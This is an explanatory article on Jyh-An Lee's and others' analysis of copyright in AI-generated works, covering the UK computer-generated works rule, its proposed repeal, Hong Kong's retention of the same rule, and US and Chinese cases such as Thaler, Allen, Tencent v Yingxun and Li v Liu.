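# Jyh-An Lee on copyright in AI-generated works

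## Who is Jyh-An Lee, and why is AI output a problem for copyright?

Jyh-An Lee is a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) who writes on intellectual property and internet law. He has examined whether an article, picture or song produced by artificial intelligence can have copyright when no human decided what it would contain, and who holds the copyright if it can. Most copyright laws assume that a work has a human author. They give the writer of a book rights in it, and other rules, such as how long those rights last, depend on knowing who the writer is. When software writes an article, it isn't obvious who the author is.

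Lee practised law in Taiwan, mainly on technology and business transactions, and holds a master's degree in law from Harvard and a doctorate from Stanford. The CUHK Faculty of Law, in its profile *Prof. Jyh-An Lee 李治安教授*, describes him as founding executive director of its Centre for Legal Innovation and Digital Society and says that bodies including the US Copyright Office and the UK High Court have cited his work. His scholarship covers Chinese trademark and trade secret law, patent licensing and cybersecurity. His 2023 curriculum vitae also lists early work on the intellectual commons, meaning creative and technical material that anyone may use, including a dissertation and a 2012 book on nonprofit organisations in the commons. He has served as legal lead in both Taiwan and Hong Kong for Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences. He later proposed, with a co-author, that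 the owner of an AI system should by default own the copyright in its output, a slightly unexpected position given his work on the commons.

Lee makes his argument about AI in two texts. The first, *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property* (Lee, Hilty and Liu, 2021), is an Oxford University Press volume that collects chapters by various writers on subjects from patent examination to legal personhood for machines. Kasznar Fekete (2023), in *Book Review*, counts nineteen chapters by twenty-five authors and notes that the book does not aim to highlight any one jurisdiction. Lee's own chapter, "Computer-generated Works under the CDPA 1988", focuses on the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, which has a special rule for works without a human author. The second text, *Copyright in AI-generated works* (Matulionyte and Lee, 2022), is about ownership and presents the joint views of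 Lee and Rita Matulionyte, then a senior lecturer at Macquarie Law School in Sydney. *Vocal Identity Under Siege by AI Voice Cloning Technologies* (Lee and Sun, 2026) compares the legal protections for a person's voice, and *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) examines when training a smaller model to imitate a larger one breaks the law.

### What copyright gives and what it requires

Copyright began as a right to copy books. England's Statute of Anne, enacted in 1710, gave authors that right for an initial fourteen years, as Hughes explains in *Who owns the Copyright in AI-generated work?* (2026). Legislators later extended copyright to plays, music and art, and made it last longer. Today the owner of copyright in a text can generally stop others from reproducing it, selling copies, adapting it or putting it online, and can sell or license those rights. In the UK, the EU and the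 US, copyright in a work by a known individual usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years.

Copyright covers expression but not facts or ideas. If a website publishes a report on the day's trading in Shanghai, anyone may repeat that the index fell by two per cent. Copyright can only prevent them from copying the report's sentences, or a substantial part of them.

To qualify for copyright, a text like this must normally be a work, have an author and be original. A market report counts as a literary work whatever its literary merit. Its author is the natural person who created it, who is normally also its first owner. The main exception is employment. Matulionyte and Lee note that an employer owns what an employee creates in the course of the job, unless a contract provides otherwise. To be original, the text must come from the author rather than be copied, and it must contain enough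 of the author's own contribution.

AI output may not meet copyright's originality requirement. HSF Kramer's *Does copyright protect AI generated works* (2023) points out that Australia, China, the EU and the UK have no express provision that the creator of a work be human, but lawyers there have understood originality to require a human's free and creative choices. Copyright could therefore protect a market report written by an analyst but not an identical one produced by a program, so a court cannot decide whether a report is protected from its text alone.

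Copyright law also protects some things without requiring originality of this kind. A record company gets rights in a sound recording, and a broadcaster in a broadcast, because each has put money into making something available to the public. Scholars call these entrepreneurial works, and call works such as novels and paintings authorial works. Matulionyte and Lee explain that the law protects authorial works for their authors' creativity and entrepreneurial works to encourage investment. A stock market report looks like an authorial work, but it is less clear whether it should count as one when no person wrote it. Much of the argument about AI involves this question.

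### How much creativity is enough?

Countries set different thresholds for originality, and the older British test was the most generous. In *University of London Press v University Tutorial Press*, a 1916 case about examination papers, the High Court held that a work was original if it came from its author and was not copied. Later courts asked whether the author had put in enough skill, labour or judgement. Hard work on a routine compilation could meet this test.

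The US Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Feist v Rural Telephone* (1991). Rural, a telephone company, had compiled a directory of its subscribers, and Feist, a publisher, had copied listings from it. The court held that copyright requires a "modicum of creativity" and that effort cannot replace it. Listing names alphabetically did not meet this standard, so Feist was free to copy them.

EU law instead requires a work to be the "author's own intellectual creation". The EU's Court of Justice extended this test to works in general in *Infopaq* (2009), a case about eleven-word extracts from newspaper articles. It later explained that authors meet the test by making free and creative choices that leave a personal mark on the work. British courts adopted the test while the UK was a member state. The Court of Appeal applied it again in *THJ v Sheridan* (2023) and treated it as different from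 the skill and labour test.

The choice of test makes no difference for most human writing, since nearly any article of a few paragraphs passes all of them, but it matters more for machine output. Under a test of skill and labour, a company could point to the months its engineers spent building the software that wrote the report. That argument would be shaky, because work on a tool is not obviously work on everything the tool later makes. Australian law makes this difficulty explicit by requiring, according to HSF Kramer, "independent intellectual effort" directed to the form that the work takes. A test based on creative choices is even harder for the company to meet, because it has to find a person whose choices show in the sentences.

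Haochen Sun of the University of Hong Kong told the HKU Bulletin (2026) that the originality requirement is "extremely low", and that copyright law could protect an enormous amount of AI-generated content. This seems right only for output to which a person has contributed something, because even a very low requirement of human creativity excludes a text with none. How many prompts or selections count as a contribution is a separate question. In a University of Akron blog post, the author wonders whether fifty binary choices or 624 prompts are enough to make someone an author, and finds almost no bright lines.

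### Assisted or generated, protected or owned

Dreamwriter, a program from the Chinese technology company Tencent, produces market reports of the kind described above. According to Matulionyte and Lee, it collects data from several sources, analyses them with machine-learning algorithms, verifies them, then writes and publishes an article. It wrote one report on the Shanghai stock market in two minutes, and no person took part while the program ran.

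If an analyst instead writes the same report in a word processor and has an AI tool correct the grammar, the analyst has determined the expression and used the machine as an instrument, so the report is an AI-assisted work. It poses no more difficulty for copyright than a poem typed in Microsoft Word, the example in Penn Law's *The question of authorship*. An AI-generated work is output whose expression no human determined. Dreamwriter's report appears to be one, but this is open to dispute because Tencent's staff had chosen the data types, the templates and the conditions that triggered the writing. A Chinese court later had to decide how much weight to give those choices.

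Chatbots make it harder to separate AI-generated works from human-authored ones. HKU Libraries, in *Key Issues with Generative AI and Copyright*, define AI-generated works as output "based solely on user prompts without direct human authorship". This definition rests on the assumption that prompting is not authorship, which is disputed. Many texts also combine human and AI writing. If an editor asks a model for a draft and rewrites half of it, the editor's half may qualify for copyright while the rest does not. US law requires human authorship but can allow this result. The New York State Bar Association explains in *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* that a work containing AI-generated material may also contain enough human authorship to support a copyright claim.

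Suppose a rival website copies Dreamwriter's report. A court must first decide whether the report has any copyright, which lawyers call the question of subsistence. If it has none, the report is in the public domain and anyone may copy it. Otherwise, the court must also decide who owns the copyright. The owner might be the company that developed the software or, if a newspaper had licensed the program and run it for its own readers, the newspaper.

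When a work has a human author, the same creative act usually brings the copyright into existence and identifies its first owner. With AI output, whether copyright subsists and who owns it become separate questions. A legislature might decide that machine-written reports deserve protection and then have to choose an owner on other grounds. Or everyone might agree that the newspaper has the best claim to the report, only for a court to find that there is no copyright to own. Tencent and a newspaper can agree by contract which of them will hold any copyright in the reports, but the contract cannot create a copyright that binds the rival website, which never signed it.

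### The argument over incentives

Whether copyright should protect AI-generated works is partly a policy question, and Matulionyte and Lee find no consensus on it. Some scholars hold that works AI generates autonomously do not need protection. Others argue that protection would increase the incentive to develop sophisticated AI and eventually bring more original works to the public.

The second view adapts the standard economic case for copyright. A novel may take years to write but costs almost nothing to copy. If anyone could sell copies, competition would push the price down towards the cost of copying, the writer would not recover the cost of writing, and fewer people would write novels. A program doesn't need an incentive to write, and Dreamwriter's two minutes of writing cost almost nothing. The argument therefore has to be about incentives for the people who pay for the software. If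 customers can have exclusive rights in an AI system's output, the system is worth more to them, so its developer can charge more and investors have more reason to fund the next one.

Each of these steps is open to question. A developer can charge for access to a system without anyone owning the output, and it may already have copyright in its code and trade secrets in its methods. A daily market report also loses most of its value within hours, so a publisher may earn its return by publishing first. The case for protection looks stronger for output with a long commercial life, such as a song or a game character, where copying could reduce revenue for years. Even for these works, supporters need to show that investment would fall short without the right, and that the gain would outweigh the harm of restricting the use of so much new material.

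Hilty, Jörg Hoffmann and Stefan Scheuerer give one of the more sceptical treatments in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, which Lee co-edited. They examine the traditional justifications for intellectual property. In a review of the book, Mezei (2022) reports that they see a shrinking role for deontological justifications, which rest on what a creator is due rather than on the consequences of protection. Even after considering utilitarian arguments about incentives and productivity, they concluded that "most AI applications lack a theoretical justification for creating exclusive rights", and Mezei agrees.

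Other critics worry about how protection would affect human creators and later users. Tan (2026), in *Introduction*, summarises Tianxiang He's argument against protecting all AI output without distinction. In He's view, such protection would give a windfall to users who contributed nothing creative, and so weaken the incentives copyright is meant to supply. He does not object to creators using AI as much as they like, but thinks "they simply should not get exclusive rights in everything that results". The Institute for Law & AI objects in particular to treating outputs as the copyrighted property of AI labs, which would then control later uses of text they did not write.

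Governments have tended to find their existing law adequate, even though those laws differ. Hong Kong has a statutory provision for computer-generated works, and its government said in a July 2024 consultation paper that the provision already covers AI-generated content and gives sufficient incentive for investment. *Reviving 'computer-generated works'* (2025) disputes that position. US law gives no protection to purely machine-made material, yet the US Copyright Office also concluded in January 2025 that existing law remains appropriate, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*. The two conclusions could both be right if copyright in AI output has little effect on investment in AI, which would favour sceptics of such copyright over its supporters.

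In their 2022 article, Matulionyte and Lee assume for the sake of argument that protection is desirable and ask only who should then own the copyright. For the debate on subsistence, they refer readers to Lee's 2021 chapter, among other works. Mezei describes that chapter as examining originality and authorship under the UK Act and also mentioning unresolved questions about justification. The article also cites the chapter for the point that machine operators, trainers and data providers can all be essential to producing an AI-generated work, a point that bears on ownership at least as much as on subsistence. Because the article assumes that protection is desirable, a reader could accept its whole argument about ownership and still think that anyone should be free to copy Dreamwriter's report.

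## Can a work with no human author be protected under UK law?

In most countries, a report like Dreamwriter's needs a human author to have copyright. But under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a text, picture or tune that a computer produces without a human author can have copyright, and the law treats the person who arranged its creation as the author. British courts have barely applied this rule, it conflicts with the modern test of originality, and the UK government proposed in March 2026 to remove it.

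### How the 1988 Act works

Suppose a London newspaper uses a program to write a daily market report, and no staff member chooses or edits the words. Section 178 of the Act, quoted in Taylor Wessing's *Who is the author of AI created art*, defines a computer-generated work as one that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". The market report appears to fit this definition. An AI-assisted report would fall under the ordinary rules instead.

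For computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, section 9(3) treats as the author whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". This is a legal fiction, because that person is not thought to have actually written the work. The fiction is necessary because other rules in the Act depend on there being an author, including the rule that the author is normally the first owner.

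The arranger gets less protection than a human author would. Copyright in a computer-generated work lasts fifty years from its creation, so a market report generated in 2026 would lose protection in 2076. If an editor had written the same report, copyright would last for the editor's life plus seventy years. The arranger can sue someone who copies the report, but has no right to be identified as its author or to object to derogatory treatment of it. Sections 79 and 81 exclude computer-generated works from these two moral rights, which protect an author's personal connection with a work.

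Parliament had the artificial intelligence of the time in mind when it passed these provisions. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says they were meant for statistical data, weather maps and the output of expert systems, which were programs that applied specialists' rules to a problem. Such material was valuable, but it was unclear whether copyright covered it. Lord Young of Graffham, then Secretary of State for Trade and Industry, told Parliament that the aim was to let people invest in AI systems with confidence.

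Ireland, New Zealand, India and Hong Kong have similar provisions, according to Matulionyte and Lee. The UK government also lists Singapore. Australia has no such provision, and its courts have refused copyright to computer-generated works, reasoning that a work with no human author lacks originality. The newspaper could expect the same result in Britain without section 9(3).

### The conflict with originality

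Section 9(3) determines who counts as the author, but a literary work must also be original to have copyright. Under current UK law, a work is original only if it expresses its author's own free and creative choices. If an editor made those choices, the market report has a human author and section 9(3) does not apply. If nobody made them, the report has an author under section 9(3) but seems to fail the originality test. Yang Chen, in *Reviving ‘computer-generated works’*, calls this the "originality paradox".

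The conflict was much less sharp in 1988, when British courts still applied the skill and labour test. A weather service could at least argue that its work setting up instruments and software met that test. Parliament did not revise section 9(3) when the EU test replaced the older one.

Matulionyte and Lee write that such a work can have copyright in the UK whether or not a human wrote it, and they do not treat the conflict as a barrier. Parliament probably intended such works to be protected, but that does not explain how the newspaper's report could pass the originality test. The UK government acknowledges an apparent contradiction. It thinks a court would be unlikely to conclude that section 9(3) can never apply, since Parliament clearly meant the section to have some effect. Without case law, however, the government finds it unclear how to define a work that is both original and wholly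 machine-authored. A court might decide that a computer-generated work is original as long as the computer did not copy it from something else, but the court would have to devise that test itself.

Another solution is to treat computer-generated works like entrepreneurial works, which the law protects to encourage investment. Lee's 2021 chapter discusses entrepreneurial works, and Matulionyte and Lee cite it and an article by Richard Arnold when they distinguish these works from authorial ones. They credit other scholars, including Lionel Bently and Brad Sherman, with the claim that computer-generated works are closer to entrepreneurial works because no human creativity goes into making them. On this view, the newspaper would deserve copyright in its market report because it paid to produce it.

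The Act's wording gives this comparison some support. Section 178 defines the producer of a film or sound recording as the person who undertakes the arrangements necessary for making it, almost the same phrase as in section 9(3). The Act also treats a record producer or a broadcaster as an "author", so it uses that word for people who have created nothing in the ordinary sense.

But the comparison does not remove the requirement of originality. A sound recording needs no creativity to be protected, and a recording of birdsong gets similar protection to a recording of music. But section 9(3) applies to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, which must be original. The comparison gives a reason for protecting the newspaper's report, but Parliament would probably have to amend the Act before a court could ignore originality altogether. Yang Chen also concludes that calling the protection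 an entrepreneurial right cannot resolve the paradox.

Lee's chapter also points to doctrinal fallacies in the idea of AI authorship. These raise doubts about whether copyright subsists at all, a question the 2022 article leaves aside. Someone who relies on that article's argument about ownership in a British case would still have to address those doubts.

Andres Guadamuz is more favourable to the UK rule. In "Do Androids Dream of Electric Copyright?", an update of his 2017 article that appears just before Lee's chapter in the same book, he argues that the rule should be the model for dealing with AI output. The rule is appealing because, if it worked as Parliament intended, a court would not have to look for human creativity in a market report or decide how many prompts make someone an author. Goold (2021), in *The curious case of computer-generated works*, criticises the provisions.

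Some critics question whether the provisions cover generative AI. Two copyright groups told the government of Hong Kong, which has the same rule, that the rule's drafters did not intend it for systems with random and unpredictable output. The groups also feared that the rule could distort decisions about whether a work is AI-assisted or AI-generated. In Britain, the argument about intention is not very strong, because Lord Young expressly linked the provisions to future AI. Parliament had mostly factual material in mind, but section 9(3) also covers musical and artistic works, and its wording does not require predictable output.

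### Nova v Mazooma and the search for an arranger

Even if the newspaper's report could have copyright, someone would have to identify the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it. Matulionyte and Lee found only one case, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), in which a British court had applied section 9(3), and it did not involve AI.

Nova designed, made and sold a coin-operated pool game called Pocket Money. The game's program built each on-screen image from stored picture files, and Nova claimed copyright in these composite frames. A player turned a knob to rotate the cue around the cue ball, then pressed a button to take the shot, and the timing of the press affected the shot's power. The frames therefore depended partly on the player, and the High Court had to consider whether the player or the programmer was their author.

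Mr Justice Kitchin decided that the programmer, Mr Jones, was the author. Jones had devised the appearance of the game's elements and the rules for generating each frame, and had written the program. The player had contributed no artistic skill or labour and had undertaken none of the arrangements. "All he has done is to play the game," the judge wrote. Nova's infringement claim failed on other grounds.

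The case is of little help with works that have no human author. Kitchin applied section 9(3) only "in so far as" each frame was a computer-generated work, so he left open whether the frames were computer-generated. Jones had designed what players saw, so it is easy to regard the frames as Jones's own creative work. The judgment also predates the EU cases that changed the test for originality, and Kitchin still wrote in terms of skill and labour. It is more useful for deciding who counts as an arranger than for deciding whether machine output can be original.

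Matulionyte and Lee find the result plausible for a video game but give three reasons not to assume that the developer of an AI system should win in the same way:

- An AI system needs a huge volume of training data, so the people who supply the data and train the system may be as important as the programmers.
- A traditional programmer writes step-by-step instructions, whereas an AI system learns from data. Its developer therefore has much less control over any particular output.
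- Many people use AI to make commercially valuable material for their own businesses. They have a stronger interest in the output than a video game player has, and often a stronger one than the developer.

Lack of control seems the most damaging point against a developer's claim. Jones could have described in advance how a frame would look after any given shot, but the developer of a language model cannot know what it will write about tomorrow's share prices. But section 9(3) requires arrangements rather than control over expression, so a developer could argue that building and training the model was the most necessary arrangement.

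The point about users' interests works better as a policy argument than as a reading of the Act, because a user can want to exploit a report without having arranged for its creation. A user who sets up a program, chooses its data sources and schedules its reports has done some arranging, but a user who types one word has done very little, however valuable the result.

The UK government nevertheless thinks the author of output from a general-purpose AI system will usually be the person who entered the prompt, though no British court has confirmed this reading. The government's view is almost the reverse of the outcome in *Nova*, but the two may be consistent, because a pool player chooses among moves that the programmer has provided for, whereas a person who asks a chatbot for a market report decides what kind of text it will produce.

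The choice becomes harder when several businesses are involved. The London newspaper might license its program from a software company, which trained it on a data supplier's archive, and a journalist might type the daily request. Under *Nova*, the software company has a good claim, while the government's approach favours the journalist and, through the ordinary rule on employees' works, the newspaper. The data supplier could say that the program would be useless without its archive. Yang Chen uses the term "contributor thicket" for the risk that too many people along the chain could qualify as authors.

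Submissions in Hong Kong show how broadly people can interpret the idea of an arranger. One copyright owner and one copyright organisation argued that the arranger should be whoever owns the works used to train the system, not the creator of the AI tool. Some technology groups wanted the law to recognise developers or trainers as authors instead. Matulionyte and Lee respond to this uncertainty by proposing that the owner of the AI system should own its output by default, so that courts would not have to compare contributions.

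### The UK government's proposal to repeal the rule

The UK government has consulted on these provisions more than once. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *UKIPO's public consultation on AI and IP* (2022) describes a consultation on whether they strike the right balance between encouraging and rewarding investment in AI creativity. The government kept the rule after that consultation. It consulted again from December 2024 to February 2025, and this time said it would prefer to remove the protection unless respondents supplied enough evidence of its benefits.

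The consultation drew 11,520 responses, but fewer than half dealt with computer-generated works. Among those who answered the questions about these works in the online survey, 78 per cent opposed keeping the current protection. Many feared that machine-made works would flood the market and compete with human creators. This percentage is a poor measure of general opinion, because most responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many followed template letters.

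The AI industry's lack of support is more telling, since the rule was supposed to encourage investment in AI. Few AI companies commented in detail, and some expected repeal not to affect them. OpenAI told the government that it does not claim copyright in what its systems generate. Its customers might still want copyright in their output, but the UK government found minimal evidence that anyone was actively using the protection.

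About a third of respondents answered a question on how repeal would affect their own organisation, and 41 per cent of these predicted a negative effect. Their most common worry in written answers was confusion, and they suggested reforming the protection instead. Other respondents proposed making it work like the right in a sound recording, or cutting its length to between two and ten years. A right like the one in sound recordings could avoid the originality problem if Parliament expressly removed the originality requirement, and a short term would suit a daily market report.

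In March 2026 the government proposed repealing the protection, subject to further monitoring of its use. It argued that works without a human author were difficult and costly to produce in the 1980s, but that AI can now make them cheaply and in large quantities. The database right, introduced in the 1990s, now probably covers some of the material Parliament had wanted to protect, such as compilations of weather data. The government also observed that the US and China attract more AI investment than the UK without an equivalent rule. This comparison is only suggestive, because investment depends on many other things and some Chinese courts have found copyright in AI output by other means.

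Repeal would mainly affect text and images that AI produces without a human author. AI-assisted works would keep ordinary copyright, and the producer of an AI-generated song would still have rights in the recording. The producer could stop a rival from copying the audio file, but probably not from recording its own version if no human had composed the tune. The London newspaper would have no comparable right in the words of its market report.

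The government has not yet turned its proposal into law. In the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026), sent on 13 October, the committee chair Caroline Dinenage told a minister that the government had "yet to set out what regulatory action it intends to take" on AI and copyright, and asked which minister was now responsible for the subject. The letter covers digital replicas, labelling and licensing but not computer-generated works, so repeal does not appear to be an urgent concern for the committee.

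### Hong Kong's decision to keep it

Hong Kong's government considered an identical provision and decided to keep it. It consulted the public from July to September 2024 and received 62 written submissions. Most respondents agreed that existing law protects AI-generated works, though many copyright owners objected to such protection. In a February 2025 paper for legislators, *Enhancement of the Copyright Ordinance regarding Protection for Artificial Intelligence Technology Development*, the government concluded that there was no sufficient reason to amend or repeal the provision.

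The government wanted to reward people who make the necessary arrangements, encourage the use of AI for creation and give businesses legal certainty when they sell the results. It also thought it was too early to legislate while the technology was changing quickly and countries had not agreed on a common approach. It planned to publish non-binding guidelines with practical examples instead of changing the law.

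This probably gives businesses little certainty. The Hong Kong government accepts that a computer-generated literary work must be original, but leaves the courts to work out what originality means for AI output. It also expects them to decide case by case who made the necessary arrangements for the work, with no "hard and fast rule". A Hong Kong newspaper with a machine-written report would know that the government favours protection, but not whether its own report qualifies or who would own the copyright. Guidelines could illustrate likely answers but would not bind a court.

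Yang Chen also disputes the policy behind the decision, arguing that protecting AI-generated content regardless of human input undermines the government's own objectives and may do more harm than good. Chen recommends using the guidelines to promote a more refined interpretation of the rule, then consulting again on whether to revise it, repeal it or replace it with a new kind of right designed for AI. The Hong Kong government had already committed to following the British consultation closely, and that consultation has since led to a proposal for repeal.

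## Where can a human contribution be found when the law requires one?

In countries without a rule like section 9(3), a company that wants copyright in a machine-made report or picture has to show that a person contributed to its expression. That person might be the developer who designed the system, the user who told it what to make, or an editor who changed the result. The US Copyright Office accepts the editor's contribution but not prompts alone. Chinese courts have credited the developer in one case and the user in others.

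### Thaler v Perlmutter

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine and tried to register copyright in one of its pictures, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". His application named the machine as the author, and the U.S. Copyright Office refused it. A district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed in March 2025. Thaler also brought the British patent case from which Matulionyte and Lee drew their ownership proposal.

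The appeals court relied mainly on the wording of the Copyright Act. The Act normally ties the length of copyright to the author's death, lets the author's widow, widower or children exercise certain rights after that, and requires an application to give the author's nationality or domicile. These provisions make little sense for a machine. American courts had already refused copyright for a garden shaped by natural forces and for messages supposedly dictated by spirits. In the spirits case, though, the court protected the way people had compiled the messages into a book.

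Thaler asked the Supreme Court to consider AI works made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that the court declined without comment on 2 March 2026. That left the ruling in place, but the court could still examine the human authorship requirement in a later case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

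The litigation did not settle how much human involvement is enough. Thaler had told the Office that the machine made the picture autonomously. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the appeals court refused to consider this argument because he had not raised it with the Office.

### What the Copyright Office accepts

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) deals with questions that Thaler's case left open. The Office had received more than 10,000 comments on AI, about half of which discussed whether AI output can be copyrighted. Most of these commenters agreed that wholly machine-made material cannot be, but they disagreed about output to which a person had contributed.

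According to the Library of Congress' *Inside the Copyright Office's Report, Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the Office concluded that AI output qualifies for copyright "only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements". In its view, prompts alone do not give users of current systems enough control. It compares prompting to commissioning a work from an artist. A customer who describes a sculpture in detail supplies ideas, while the sculptor decides how to express them. But in one American case, a man who told a printer exactly how to combine a set of maps could be their author, because the printer only had to carry out the instructions. An image model is closer to the sculptor, because its output contains details the user did not choose, such as the shape of the clouds when the prompt only asks for a lighthouse at dusk.

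According to the Office, repeated prompting does not strengthen a user's claim to authorship. The National Law Review quotes the Office's comparison of this process to "re-rolling" dice, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them. The Office also rejects the idea that users become authors by picking the output they like. *Understanding the copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) explains that the Office thinks these users have accepted the system's interpretation of their prompt rather than created the expression themselves.

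Some commenters objected that artists often work with chance, and gave Jackson Pollock's drip paintings as an example. The Office answered that an author needs control over the work but does not have to predict it. Pollock could not foresee every splash, but he chose the colours and decided where each layer went.

The comparison with dice fits a user who keeps submitting the same prompt, but it is less convincing for one who works methodically. Some image generators let users fix the "seed", a number that sets the random starting point, so that the same prompt produces nearly the same picture each time. A user can then change one phrase and see what difference it makes. The model still draws the details, but the user is doing more than trying again at random. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* quotes the Office as saying that "a different conclusion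 may be called for" if future systems let prompts closely control the expression.

The Office does accept other kinds of human contribution. If an artist gives a model a drawing, the artist's copyright covers whatever remains visible of it in the output. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) describes a hand-drawn illustration that an artist ran through an AI system and then registered for its human part only. A person can also have copyright in how they select and arrange AI material. In 2023 the Office registered the text and layout of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* but not its individual Midjourney images. A film with AI-generated special effects can have copyright as a film even if the effects alone cannot.

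Editing can count too, including some editing done with AI. Midjourney lets users mark a region of a picture and regenerate only that part with a new prompt, for example to replace a path with a stream. The Office says such tools can let users control where individual elements go, so the result may qualify, depending on the case. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) welcomes this but doubts that anyone can separate such editing from repeated prompting. The objection has some force, because the user chooses where the stream goes but the model still draws it. The Office would have to explain why choosing the location can be enough when describing the whole scene is not.

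### Allen v Perlmutter

Jason Allen is challenging the Office's position in court. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and he applied to register it that September without mentioning AI. The Office learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he entered prompts at least 624 times, received four candidate images each time and asked for variations on the ones he preferred. He then enlarged his chosen image, corrected details and flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again with another AI tool.

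The Office agreed that Allen had added creative work after Midjourney produced the image. It offered to register that work if he disclaimed the Midjourney image, but he declined and sued in 2024. The dispute is therefore only about whether his registration can cover the entire picture. American copyright arises without registration, but the owner of a US work generally has to register it before suing an infringer. A limited registration would matter if someone copied only the Midjourney image.

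Allen relies on the number of his prompts, but the Office replies that he would not have needed hundreds of attempts if prompts controlled the picture. Effort alone cannot establish originality in US law, so Allen would do better to show that particular changes in his wording produced particular changes in the image. However, he refused to give the Office his prompts and described only the kinds he had used. The court normally reviews only the material that was before the agency, so his case may be a poor test for artists who document every step.

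The outcome may also depend on how far the court defers to the Office. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* (2024), federal courts have interpreted statutes independently, but they still generally respect an agency's findings of fact. Battat (2026) argues that the Office will therefore have much more influence if authorship is a question of fact than if it is a question of law. The Office says that it applied settled law to the facts of Allen's application and that the court should defer to it.

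The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). Other disputes involve far fewer prompts. Brumfiel's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) reports on a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character that looks like a cartoon stick and took seven prompts to make. Under the Copyright Office's approach, those prompts would not be enough for copyright unless the creator also supplied or edited some of the expression.

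### Tencent v Yingxun and the developer's choices

A Chinese court had already found human authorship in the design of an AI system. Tencent sued Shanghai Yingxun Technology for copying a report on the Shanghai stock market written by Tencent's AI system, Dreamwriter. Yingxun argued that the report had no copyright because no human creativity went into it, but a district court in Shenzhen ruled for Tencent in December 2019.

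The court accepted that Dreamwriter had followed fixed rules, algorithms and templates without human involvement, but it looked at what Tencent's staff had done beforehand. They had selected the type and format of the data, set the conditions that triggered an article, designed templates for its structure, prepared the body of text the system used, and trained the algorithm that checked the data. The court found that the report reflected these personal choices and was therefore original.

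Matulionyte and Lee compare this reasoning to the law on compilations. An anthology can have copyright because its editor chose and ordered the poems, even if the editor wrote none of them. Similarly, the court found originality in how Tencent's staff set criteria for selecting and arranging data. The comparison is helpful but not exact, because an anthologist chooses the poems themselves, while Tencent's staff chose rules that the software later applied to market figures they had not seen.

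Matulionyte and Lee consider the ruling exceptional and doubt that it would work for all AI systems. As with *Nova*, they object that AI developers often have too little control over the output. Many models are opaque, and sometimes even their developers cannot fully explain or predict what the models produce. A court would therefore struggle to find that the output reflects the developers' skill or judgement.

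This objection is strong against the developer of a general-purpose language model, who has not chosen a template for a market report and may not know that anyone will ask for one. But a newspaper that uses the model could choose the data sources, write a detailed template and schedule a report for every afternoon. It would then have done, as a user, much of what Tencent's staff did. Tencent both developed and used Dreamwriter, so the court did not have to decide which role mattered. The court's reasoning might therefore support a careful user today better than it supports a developer.

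### Feilin v Baidu and the user's keyword

The Beijing Internet Court considered the roles of developer and user separately in *Feilin v Baidu*, decided in April 2019. Feilin, a law firm, had published an article on court cases in the film and entertainment industry. Baidu argued that the article had no copyright because it was simply the result of a search in a Wolters Kluwer legal database. The database had automatically produced a report with statistics and charts on matters such as types of claim, amounts in dispute and the courts involved.

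Feilin won because its article also contained original material. The court still found that the database report had no author. The programmer had not run the search, so the report did not convey the programmer's original expression. The user had only typed a keyword, which was not original expression either. The database had created the report, but it could not be an author because it was not a natural person.

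The court still thought that someone should have rights in the report, because it had commercial value and was useful to share. It preferred the user to the developer because the developer had already earned a return by licensing the software or owning rights in it, while the user had a plan for the report and more reason to distribute it. Matulionyte and Lee note that the court did not base this discussion on existing Chinese copyright law and that the discussion was not the judgment's main conclusion. They describe it as "at most, the judge's personal normative viewpoint".

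They also disagree with giving the user an exclusive right. Feilin had typed only the word "film" and had invested very little in the system, so its contribution to the report was negligible. They argue that a licence from a more legitimate owner could let the user exploit the report just as well. An ordinary licence would let Feilin publish the report but might not let it stop Baidu from doing the same, so Feilin would need an exclusive licence for equivalent protection. The argument also depends on someone else having a better claim, but the court had found that the programmer was not the author.

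### Li v Liu and the demand for proof

The Beijing Internet Court reached a different result in *Li v Liu* (2023), where the user had done much more. Li used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a picture of a young woman and posted it online. Liu used it to illustrate a poem and removed Li's watermark. The court held that copyright protected the picture and that Li was its author.

Li chose and ordered many prompts describing the woman, her pose and the lighting, and set technical parameters. After seeing the first result, Li added prompts and changed settings until the picture was satisfactory. The court found that these steps reflected Li's aesthetic choices and personal judgement. It rejected the model's designers as authors because they had made a tool and did not intend to create this picture.

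This ruling is compatible with *Feilin*, because a court can find originality in a long series of choices and none in a single keyword. It is much harder to reconcile with the US position, because the Beijing court treated repeated adjustment as evidence of authorship, while the Copyright Office compares it to rolling dice. Li could show that changing the prompts changed the picture, but that proves influence over the picture but not control of its details. Matulionyte and Lee's point about opaque models also applies here, since a user usually understands a model even less than its developer does.

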